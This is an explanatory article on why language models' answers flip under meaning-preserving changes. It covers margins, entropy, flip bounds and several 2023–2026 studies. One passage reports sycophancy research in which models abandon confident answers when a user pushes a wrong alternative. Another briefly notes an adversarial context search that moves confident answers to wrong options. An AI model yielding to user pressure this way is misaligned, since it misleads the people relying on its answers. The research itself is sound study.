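# Low confidence, narrow margins and answer flips in language models

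## What an answer flip is and how a margin is measured

An answer flip occurs when a change to the input keeps its meaning but changes the language model's chosen answer. Examples of such changes are rephrasing the question, changing the layout of the options or introducing a typing error. One explanation is that flips happen mostly on questions where the model's top two answers were nearly tied, so a small effect was enough to reverse them.

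Suppose a model answers the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. It gives Jupiter, the correct answer, a probability of 0.49 and Saturn 0.40. If the question is instead "On which planet does a day last the least time?", with the same options, the model gives Saturn 0.50 and Jupiter 0.41. The answer has flipped from right to wrong, although no option's probability moved by more than a tenth. These numbers are invented, but real cases look much the same. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents from a French question that asked for 30,000/10/10, leaving the numbers and options unchanged. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B still chose 300 after the first few edits but switched to a wrong option after one more.

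### From raw scores to a margin

At each step a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, the logit. Multiple-choice tests use these scores to determine the model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) takes the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer. Yu and colleagues end each prompt with the French for "The correct option is (" and score "A)", "B)" and so on as continuations, so the model never has to write an answer. Other tests score the full text of each option instead of its letter. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which rewords the options, describes a flip between two nearly identical phrases whose log-likelihoods (the logarithms of their probabilities) were −8.2 and −8.1.

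The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z is an option's logit and p its probability. For the planet question:

| Option | Logit, first wording | Probability | Logit, second wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
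| Jupiter | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| Saturn | 1.8 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| Neptune | −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.04 |

Under the first wording, the four powers of e are about 1.00, 7.39, 6.05 and 0.61, which sum to 15.05. The model's confidence is the probability of its chosen answer, here 7.39 / 15.05 = 0.49. The margin is the gap between the top two answers, measured either in logits (2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2) or in probability (0.49 − 0.40 = 0.09). Entropy measures how spread out all four probabilities are. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, which is 1.48 bits here, against a maximum of 2 bits when all four are equally likely. The rewording moved Jupiter from 0.2 logits ahead of Saturn to 0.2 behind, a shift of 0.4. If the logits had been 5.0 for Jupiter and 1.0 for Saturn, the confidence would have been 0.97 and the entropy 0.22 bits, and the same shift would have left Jupiter 3.6 logits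 ahead.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters most for confident answers. Doubling the logit margin from 4 to 8 raises the probability margin only from 0.95 to 0.999, so two answers with nearly equal probability margins can be very different distances from a flip. Many testers can see only log-probabilities, but for single-token answers these give the same margin as logits, because at any one position the two differ by the same constant for every option.

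Confidence, margin and entropy all rank questions in the same order when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, one question might have answer probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. Confidence is 0.50 for both. The first question has lower entropy (1.14 bits against 1.79), which suggests more certainty, but it is far closer to a flip because its probability margin is 0.02, compared with 0.33 for the second. A study that finds flips at high entropy has therefore not quite shown that they occur at narrow margins. Margins are also harder to measure for free-form answers, because there is no fixed list of options to take the runner-up from.

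A flip happens only when the gap between two answers changes sign, so it is a coarse signal of a more gradual change. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that a model can give the same response to every version of a prompt while the probability of that response varies considerably. They count this variation as sensitivity too, so their index compares probabilities.

### Which changes keep the meaning

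A meaning-preserving change is a paraphrase, a change of format, a typo or an irrelevant addition that leaves the correct answer the same. It is easy to change the correct answer by accident. For example, "Is a collapsed lung present?" and "Can you rule out a collapsed lung?" are similar questions about a chest X-ray, but they call for opposite answers. If there is no collapsed lung, the correct replies are "no" and "yes". A model that changes its answer between them is behaving correctly, but a careless test would record a flip.

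For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) built a benchmark of chest X-ray questions and had a second language model check each paraphrase that GPT-4 had written. They kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. The check rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation. Measuring how similar two questions are can't replace this check. They also used a similarity threshold, and still needed a separate rule to remove pairs that mixed phrases like "rule out" with phrases like "evidence of".

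Small spelling changes carry the same risk. Yu and colleagues dropped apostrophes from French text, but had to exclude cases such as *d'eux* ("of them"), which becomes *deux* ("two") without its apostrophe. In an arithmetic problem, that would change the question. Reordering the options also requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Ok and colleagues compare the content of the chosen options and ignore their letters, so a model that answers "A" under every ordering has flipped, because "A" stands for something different each time.

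In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions, then filtered the results. They discarded near-copies, had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and used a separate model to test whether the two versions implied each other. Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

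That agreement is good, but the remaining disagreements could still affect many questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, agreement was 92.4% and each question had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement marked a faulty paraphrase, and these were spread randomly, nearly half of the questions would have at least one. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge of the paraphrases. The share of questions on which the model's majority answer differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 13.7% to 13.1% for the weaker LLaMA-3 8B. Stricter filtering also left fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, bad paraphrases probably account for a fair part of the flips in strong models on easy questions, but for little of the instability in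 weak models.

### How common flips are

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer flips. When each item has several rewordings, one way to compute the rate is to count an item if any rewording changes its answer, and another is to average over all the rewordings. If each of eight rewordings independently had a 5% chance of flipping an item, the average rate would be 5% and the any-rewording rate would be 34%. Rewordings of the same item tend to give the same result, so in practice the any-rewording rate would fall between those two figures. The choice of rule seems to matter less when the aim is only to rank models. On 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that an any-paraphrase rate and the share of all paraphrase pairs that disagreed put the models in the same order.

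Faghih and colleagues report rates under two rules for 13 models on four benchmarks. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label of the original answer differs from the majority label across the paraphrases. The conflict rate is the share of question sets that contain at least two different labels. The labels are "correct" and "incorrect", plus "not attempted" on the two factual benchmarks. The models always generated their most probable next token, which removes deliberate randomness, though identical inputs can still give different answers on repeated runs. Across the 13 models the mismatch rate reached 23% and the conflict rate 47.6%. Both maxima came from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the test. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model though no longer a recent one, did better but was far from stable:

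| GPT-4.1 on | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority vote | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
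| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.5% |

The last two columns compare the original answer with the majority vote, and "wrong" in them includes "not attempted". The right-to-wrong column is a percentage of the answers that were originally right, while the wrong-to-right column is a percentage of the much smaller number that were originally wrong, which makes its changes look larger. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 first answered about 309 of 405 questions correctly. Under the majority vote, about 18 of those became wrong and about 13 of the other 96 became right. The net loss is 5 questions, or 1.2 percentage points, although 31 answers changed between right and wrong. On MATH-500, only about eight of the original answers were wrong, so the 12.5% is a single question.

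Accuracy can stay the same even when answers flip. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both before and after the majority vote, although the mismatch rate was 23.1%. Comparing correctness labels also misses some flips, because an answer that changes from one wrong number to another is still labeled "incorrect". When GPT-3.5 answered two randomly chosen paraphrases of a GSM8K question, its answers differed in label 16% of the time and in the number given 24% of the time.

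### Three claims about margins

None of these prevalence figures involves a margin. The statement that flips happen at near-ties can mean three things. The weakest, the likelihood claim, is that a narrow-margin question is more likely to flip than a wide-margin one. The share claim is that most flips come from narrow-margin questions. The stability claim is that answers with wide margins do not flip.

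Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 have narrow margins and 900 have wide margins. If 30% of the narrow-margin questions and 5% of the wide-margin questions flip, the narrow-margin questions are six times as likely to flip but account for only 30 of the 75 flips. The likelihood claim is then true, but the share claim is false. If only 1% of the wide-margin questions flipped, the share claim would also be true, because narrow-margin questions would account for 30 of the 39 flips. The other nine would be confident flips (flips on questions with wide margins), which are a problem for anyone relying on the stability claim for individual answers.

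The usual measure for the likelihood claim is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen flipping question above a randomly chosen stable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three flipping questions have margins of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and three stable ones have margins of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The flipping question has the narrower margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Ok and colleagues found a median of 0.85 when they reordered options across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. This strongly supports the likelihood claim but doesn't settle the share claim, because the AUROC doesn't depend on how many flipping and stable questions there are.

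For each of six models, Yu and colleagues divided the questions the model first answered correctly into four equal groups by probability margin. The narrowest group contained between 63% and 97% of the right-to-wrong flips, depending on the model and the number of edits, compared with the 25% expected if flips were spread evenly. This is good evidence that narrow-margin questions account for a large share of flips under light spelling changes. However, it covers only flips away from a correct answer, and the narrowest quarter is defined relative to each model, so it can include fairly wide margins in a model that is usually confident.

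The evidence that confident answers are stable is stronger for slight disturbances than for deliberate attempts to change the answer. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) covers text classifiers that processed identical text under different computing conditions, such as reduced numerical precision. Label changes clustered at small margins, and examples with wide margins kept their labels. *JevOut* (2026) describes a much harder test, a search for added context that would move a system towards a particular wrong option. Among decisions where the correct option had started with a probability of at least 0.9, the search succeeded in 45.5% of cases on one system and in 59% to 67% on three others. Because the search kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of attempts, these rates do not measure how often an ordinary rewording would flip a confident answer. They do show that high confidence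 does not protect an answer against every natural-looking addition to the input.

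## The arithmetic linking margins to flips

Part of the link between margins and flips follows from arithmetic alone. The rest depends on how far and in what direction a change to the input moves the logits, which determines whether the margin is wide enough to keep the answer stable.

### The flip condition

Let *a* be the model's original answer and *b* another option, with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$. The gap between them is $g = z_a - z_b$. If a rewording changes the two logits by $d_a$ and $d_b$, the shift towards *b* is $d_b - d_a$, and the new gap is

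$$g' = g - (d_b - d_a)$$

Option *b* overtakes *a* only when the shift exceeds the gap. In the planet question, the shift of 0.4 towards Saturn was twice the gap of 0.2.

With more than two options, each rival has its own gap and shift. The runner-up needs the smallest shift to win, but another option may shift further and win instead. Suppose Saturn is 0.2 behind Jupiter and Mars is 2.0 behind. A rewording that brings Saturn 0.1 closer and Mars 2.5 closer flips the answer to Mars. Such cases seem to be a minority when shifts are small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 copies altered by compression (storing weights with fewer bits, or deleting some) or by added noise. It counted a flip whenever the most probable next token changed. Where a copy's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's, the original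 runner-up took over in a median of 87% of flips.

A flip rate is also hard to interpret on its own, because a flip depends on both the original gap and the size of the shift. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. These prompts are not meaning-preserving changes, but the same arithmetic applies. If a suggestion shifts each of two models by 2 logits towards the wrong answer, a model that favoured the correct answer by 1 logit flips and one that favoured it by 3 does not. To separate the two quantities, Yao and colleagues sorted questions into five equal groups by original gap and compared suggestions within each group.

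### Margins that cannot flip

Suppose that no logit moves by more than *e*, up or down. The original answer's logit then falls by at most *e* and any rival's rises by at most *e*, so every gap shrinks by at most 2*e*:

$$z_a' - z_b' \ge (z_a - e) - (z_b + e) = g - 2e$$

If the margin is above 2*e*, every gap stays positive and the answer cannot flip. *Same Text, Different Prediction* proves this guarantee and a sharper version, which replaces 2*e* with the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. This works because adding the same amount to every logit changes no gap. In the planet question, the four changes were 0, −0.1, +0.3 and 0. The largest movement is 0.3, so the simple guarantee covers margins above 0.6. The sharper one covers margins above 0.4, the difference between +0.3 and −0.1.

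The probability version uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the answer probabilities. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the total lost by some answers equals the total gained by others, and total variation is that amount. No single answer can lose or gain more than that, so the gap between two answers shrinks by at most twice the total variation. An answer with a probability margin wider than this cannot flip. For the planet question, the total variation was 0.09, so a flip was possible at any probability margin up to about 0.19, and the actual margin was 0.09.

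An answer whose margin is below the threshold can flip but won't necessarily do so, because the logits may move the other way or hardly at all. Felicio independently proves the same probability result and uses it to limit how many confident answers can flip. An answer with a probability margin of 0.9 can flip only if its total variation is at least 0.45. If the average total variation across a test is 0.01, at most about 2.2% of the answers (0.01 / 0.45) can have moved that far. Confident flips must therefore be rare when the average total variation is small.

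Measured flip rates in Felicio's compressed models were far below the corresponding ceiling for all margins together, at a median of 16% of that ceiling. The inequality held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked. This confirms that the measurements were sound but doesn't support the explanation, because the inequality is proved and holds whether or not the explanation is correct.

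To use the guarantee in advance, a tester needs a value for *e*. For rounding errors, the tester can estimate it by running the same inputs under many computing conditions and recording how far the logits move. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes training that widens margins to withstand such errors. The most efficient target was a margin of twice a measured quantile of the noise, which is the 2*e* rule with a typical bound in place of the worst case. Training did not shrink the largest errors, so flips remained possible at the same margins as before, but they happened less often. Rewordings have no comparable bound, because nobody can list every paraphrase of a question and an untested one may move the logits further than all those tested.

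### Entropy and margin with two answers

When there are only two answers, the logit margin *m* determines both probabilities. The chosen answer has

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

(the *e* here is the mathematical constant), and the other has 1 − *p*. Entropy is highest at *p* = 0.5, where *m* = 0, and falls steadily as *p* rises towards 1. In natural-logarithm units, its rate of change is

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p\,(1-p)$$

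which is negative for every positive margin. A question with a wider margin therefore always has lower entropy. Margins of 0.2, 1 and 3 correspond to entropies of 0.99, 0.84 and 0.28 bits.

Because the two scores rank yes/no questions identically, they have the same AUROC for predicting flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, rely on this equivalence when they use entropy to find unstable answers about chest X-rays. A good result for entropy on yes/no questions is therefore also a good result for margins, and reporting both does not provide independent evidence.

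### Random shifts

The guarantee concerns the largest possible shift. To estimate how often answers flip, it is more useful to treat shifts as random. Suppose there are two answers, and a rewording moves the gap by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, the spread. The rewording is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. An answer with logit margin *m* flips when the shift towards the other answer exceeds *m*, which has the probability

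$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With a spread of 0.8, a margin of 1 is 1.25 standard deviations wide, and a normal variable goes that far in a given direction about 11% of the time.

| Logit margin | Confidence | Flip chance, all questions with *s* = 0.8 | Flip chance, 5% of questions with *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 40% | 41% |
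| 1 | 73% | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.009% | 1.1% |

These figures are illustrative, and the third column shows the explanation at its strongest. An answer given with 55% confidence flips in two of every five rewordings, and one given with 95% confidence flips in about one of every 11,000.

The last column keeps the spread at 0.8 for 95% of questions at each margin and raises it to 4 for the other 5%. At margin 0.2 the flip chance barely changes, because a near-tie is almost a coin toss under either spread. At margin 3 the flip chance rises more than a hundredfold. The sensitive 5% of questions flip 23% of the time at that margin and account for over 99% of the flips.

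This difference matters most on tests that are easy for the model. Imagine 1,000 questions, 100 with a margin of 0.2, another 100 with a margin of 1, and 800 with a margin of 3. If every question has a spread of 0.8, rewording each one once flips about 51 answers, almost none of them among the 800 questions with a margin of 3. If 5% of questions instead have a spread of 4, about 62 answers flip, and nine of them (15%) are among those 800. The total and the flip rates at narrow margins are similar in the two cases. A tester with only a few dozen high-confidence questions would probably see no difference.

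In the formula, the flip chance depends only on the ratio of margin to spread. Doubling all of a model's logits would raise an answer's margin from 1 to 2 and its confidence from 73% to 88%. The spread would also double, so the flip chance would stay at 11%. Two models can therefore have the same confidence in an answer but different chances of flipping it.

The average flip rate depends mainly on how many questions are close to a tie. For small shifts, Felicio derives the approximation

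$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{density of margins at zero}) \times (\text{mean absolute shift})$$

If 1% of questions have margins below 0.1 logits, the density of margins near zero is 0.1 per logit. If shifts in the margin have a spread of 0.8 logits, the mean absolute shift is 0.64 logits. The flip rate is then about half the product of 0.1 and 0.64, or 3.2%, because only shifts towards the rival answer can cause a flip. If margins are distributed evenly over the range that matters, 79% of flips come from margins narrower than one spread and 98% from margins narrower than two. In this simple model, narrow margins account for most flips almost automatically, although a large group of confident questions with bigger shifts would weaken this result.

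Compression fits the assumptions well. Among positions with a margin below 1, Felicio found that the gap narrowed in a median of 50.4% of cases, so shifts went both ways about equally often. The approximation also predicted flip rates closely, with a median ratio of observed to predicted flips between 0.93 and 1.09 on each of five sets of text. These results may not carry over to rewordings, because a rewording changes the input, while compression only disturbs the computation on a fixed input.

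*Same Text, Different Prediction* shows why that distinction matters. Among classifier decisions with a logit margin of at least 4, switching to lower precision or moving from a GPU to a quantized CPU service changed no labels in 3.65 million comparisons. Changing the amount of padding (filler tokens that bring texts to equal length) flipped 312 of 74,745 decisions with more than two classes (0.4%). In the affected models, padding moved every real word to a new position, so the model processed a different input for the same text. A guarantee or a spread estimated from rounding errors would not have covered these flips.

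Paraphrases can cause much larger shifts. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a chest X-ray for which the question "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75 in favor of "yes", or 99.98% confidence. "Is pleural fluid present?" gave 0.625 in favor of "no", a shift of 9.375. With a spread of 0.8, a flip from the original margin would be almost impossible, while with a spread of 4, about 1.4% of answers at that margin would flip. The example comes from a collection of flips, so it shows that shifts of this size occur but not how often.

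### Shifts that go the same way

The normal model assumes that shifts have no preferred direction. Some changes to the input instead move nearly every question towards the same answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added a random Wikipedia passage to yes/no questions about images and measured the signed margin, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The margin after the addition was close to a straight-line function of the original:

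$$m_{\text{new}} \approx a\,m_{\text{old}} + b$$

For two models on four benchmarks, the slope *a* was between 0.48 and 0.62 and the intercept *b* between −0.92 and −1.61. The line accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the new margins.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, the slope was 0.55 and the intercept −1.05. The line crosses zero at an original margin of 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.9, which moves the flip threshold from 0 to 1.9. According to the fit, every "yes" with a margin below 1.9 becomes "no", including answers with 85% confidence, while a "no" at only 55% confidence stays "no" and becomes more confident. Stability therefore depends on which answer the model gave as well as on how wide the margin was.

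Another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had even more one-sided results. When the prompt introduced the passage as possibly related to the image, the share of "yes" answers fell by 11.6 to 41.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The flip rates ranged from 11.6% to 42.0% and were within 0.3 points of the fall in "yes" answers on each benchmark, so almost every flip must have gone from "yes" to "no". If the shifts had been purely random, flips in the two directions would have partly canceled.

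In the normal model, a common shift *c* reduces the margin of answers it works against, which flip with probability Φ(−(*m* − *c*)/*s*), and increases the margin of answers it favors, which flip with probability Φ(−(*m* + *c*)/*s*). For example, two answers with a margin of 1 logit both have 73% confidence, but with a common shift of 1 and a spread of 0.8, the answer the shift works against has a 50% chance of flipping and the one it favors has a 0.6% chance. Answers with narrow margins still flip more often overall, but knowing the direction of the shift as well as the margin would predict flips better.

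The slope below 1, by contrast, shrinks every margin in proportion, so wide margins lose the most in absolute terms. With the LLaVA fit, a margin of 8 shifts by 4.65 to 3.35, and the answer holds. A margin of 1 shifts by only 1.5 and flips. Confident answers can therefore shift a lot on average and still be stable if most of the shift is shrinkage. Wang and colleagues suggest that both effects come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. The added passage would take some weight away from the image and question, which would shrink the margin, and would also add a pull of its own. They have not established that this is the cause.

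Common shifts can be measured and reversed. Wang and colleagues fitted the line on one part of each benchmark and used it to correct the margins on the rest of that benchmark. This cut LLaVA's flip rate from 16.6% to 6.1% on one benchmark and from 36.3% to 14.8% on another. More than half of the flips came from a shift predictable from the original margin, and the rest came from variation the line did not capture.

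### The Taylor-expansion bound

Neither the random model nor the fitted line explains why same-meaning prompts should produce different logits at all. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this through the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at each layer of the model. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let *f* be the log-probability of the correct answer as a function of the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in *f* by its slope at the starting point:

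$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0) \cdot (\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0)$$

The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a product of two vectors by their lengths, then gives

$$|f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0)| \lesssim \|\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)\| \times \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

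The change can be large only if the answer is sensitive to the hidden state or the two hidden states are far apart. Applying the same step to the gap between two answers would bound how much that gap can shift, and so indicate which margins are wide enough to prevent a flip, as far as the first-order approximation holds.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models of up to about 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier that they trained drew pictures of the same class together. Liu and Chu conclude that prompt sensitivity persists because the language models instead spread same-meaning prompts apart.

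The bound supports only the weaker conclusion that a large change is possible. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the difference between hidden states is (4, −3), with length 5. The bound is 2.5, but the predicted change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, because the prompts differ in a direction that does not affect the answer. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling.

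Liu and Chu got better evidence by intervening directly. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of a same-meaning prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, on one benchmark, the average difference in the correct answer's log-probability between the two prompts fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference between hidden states therefore causes part of the change in output, as expected when most of the later computation starts from the same numbers. The original difference of 2.49 means that the correct answer's probability typically changed by a factor of about 12. This figure can't be converted directly into a shift in the margin, because Liu and Chu followed one answer's log-probability and not the gap between two.

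Liu and Chu also used a regression to predict the next token's logit from the template and the question, then divided the variation between the two. Templates explained more of it than questions did in every model except GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. It would be easy to read this as showing that wording matters more than content for the answer, but variation in a logit need not affect any margin:

| | Correct answer's logit | Rival's logit | Margin |
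|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1, question 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template 1, question 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Template 2, question 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Template 2, question 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

In this invented case, the template explains 94% of the variation in the correct answer's logit, yet no answer is any closer to flipping. Something similar probably happened in the real test. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes an option letter a likely next token, while others stop after the last option. That difference would raise or lower the logits of all the letters together. Templates affect flips only by raising or lowering some letters' logits more than others', which the variance analysis does not measure.

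### Why the strength of the link has to be measured

When there are two possible answers and shifts have the same distribution at every margin, the chance of a flip cannot rise as the margin widens, because any shift large enough to overcome a margin of 3 would also overcome a margin of 1. This holds even if the shifts are not normally distributed. Narrow-margin answers therefore flip at least as often as wide-margin ones, and more often if any shifts fall between the two margins. If the distribution is the same at every margin, the claim that narrow-margin answers are more likely to flip is close to a matter of arithmetic, and evidence for it is not very surprising.

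The condition can fail. If the spread were always 0.8 times the margin, the flip chance would be 11% for every answer, however confident. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user objected to an answer and named an alternative. Most post-trained models changed high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. This shows that a real change to the input can remove the link between confidence and flips, but rewordings may behave differently because they don't put pressure on the model as an objection does. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not claim that the flip chance under rewording rises steadily with entropy.

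Flip rates at several margins can reveal which case applies. The formula can be solved for the spread that would produce each observed rate, and in the simple model that spread is the same at every margin. For the last column of the flip-chance table, where 5% of questions had a spread of 4, the calculated spread is 0.83 at margin 0.2, 0.85 at margin 1 and 1.3 at margin 3. A rise like this suggests that some confident answers undergo much larger shifts than the near-ties would indicate. Detecting it takes many hundreds of confident questions, because only about 1 in 100 of them flip.

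## Experiments that compare margins with flips

A direct test of the explanation needs the model's margin on the original input and a separate record of which answers later changed. Neither of the two early studies that proposed the explanation had both.

### Early studies of option order and prompt templates

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options in five benchmarks for GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. For each benchmark, they compared accuracy under the least favorable order for each question with accuracy under the most favorable one. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84% to 97% on a logic test and from 27% to 80% on abstract algebra. They conjectured that order changes the answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and is also biased toward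 certain positions in the list.

They had no direct measure of either model's confidence, so they looked for indirect signs of uncertainty. Benchmarks with more errors had larger gaps. More than 60% of the questions that were sensitive for GPT-4 were also sensitive for InstructGPT, and many had options with similar meanings, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". They also asked the models whether more than one option was highly probable, and the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions. Without the same figure for stable questions, we can't tell whether a "yes" is associated with flips.

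In another test, they held the model's top two options in fixed positions and reordered only the others. This left between 1% and 38% of the original gap, which suggests that most of the effect depends on the positions of the top two options. But fixing two options would shrink the gap anyway, because it leaves far fewer orders to try: six instead of 120 with five options, two instead of 24 with four, and only one with three.

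In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) read probabilities from the models. They put each question into 12 prompt templates and scored its sensitivity as the share of template pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. A question with one wrong answer in 12 scores 11/66, or 0.17. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the confidence of three open models fell as sensitivity rose. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that sensitivity is "essentially a reflection of the model's confidence level".

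ProSA measured confidence by averaging the probability of the top option over the same 12 prompts that defined sensitivity, so the average includes the effects of rewording. Suppose a question with two options has a margin of 3 logits under the first template, which is 95% confidence. A second template cuts the margin to 0.5, and a third puts the other answer ahead by 0.5. Confidence is 62% under each of those, and the average over all three is 73%. Another question stays at 95% under all three templates. Both questions had the same confidence under the first template, so that confidence could not have predicted which one would flip, but the average makes the first question look uncertain. Real near-ties also have low averages, so the ProSA result fits the near-tie explanation, but it cannot separate near-ties from confident answers that a template disrupted.

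### Spelling changes in French

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the margin only on the original question. They used seven French tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, review ratings and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They made three kinds of edit, which were dropping apostrophes, removing accents, and adding typing errors that replace a letter with its neighbor on a French keyboard. For each kind of edit, they chose 200 questions from each task. Each question had an original, a lightly edited and a heavily edited version, for a total of 4,200 triplets. Light editing changed about 2.5% of words for apostrophes and 5% for the other two kinds. Heavy editing kept those changes and added about as many more.

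They tested three Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 3,360 of the triplets and used the rest to fit a calibration adjustment. Heavy editing changed between 4.5% and 11.5% of answers, depending on the model.

The concentration of right-to-wrong flips in the narrowest quarter of margins is easier to interpret as a flip rate. Qwen3-8B answered 2,485 original questions correctly, so each quarter held about 621. Heavy editing turned 115 of those answers wrong, and 99 of the 115 (86%) were in the narrowest quarter. About 16% of the narrowest quarter therefore flipped, compared with 0.9% of the other three quarters (16 of 1,864). The same calculation for all six models under heavy editing gives:

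| Model | Originally right | Became wrong | Share of these in the narrowest quarter | Flip rate, narrowest quarter | Flip rate, other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,485 | 115 | 86% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,634 | 90 | 83% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,710 | 79 | 94% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,097 | 178 | 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,549 | 116 | 85% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
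| Gemma-3-27B | 2,643 | 90 | 87% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

Narrow-margin answers were 5 to 44 times as likely to flip as the rest, but at least 78% of them stayed the same in every model. This is expected, because a narrow margin allows a flip but does not force one. In Qwen3-32B, flips almost always required a narrow margin, and only five of about 2,030 other answers flipped.

Heavier editing should produce larger shifts, which can overturn wider margins. Consistent with this, the narrowest quarter of margins held a smaller share of the flips under heavy editing than under light editing in five of the six models. In Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 96% to 83%. Gemma-3-4B is the main exception to the general concentration of flips in the narrowest quarter, because 37% of its flips came from wider margins.

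Under heavy editing, Qwen3-8B changed 198 answers: 115 from right to wrong, 55 from wrong to right and 28 from one wrong answer to another. Its wrong answers changed about twice as often as its right ones (9.5% against 4.6%). Wrong answers probably have narrower margins on average, which would explain the difference, but the published quarters include only answers that were right at first, so they don't show whether this is true.

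### How far the margins moved

Yu and colleagues also measured how much the edits reduced the logit margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the correct option and the best wrong option. Across all questions, heavy editing reduced the margin by an average of 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the model. On questions where the answer went from right to wrong, the average reduction was 0.87 to 1.46 in the Qwen3 models and 3.35 to 3.81 in the Gemma models.

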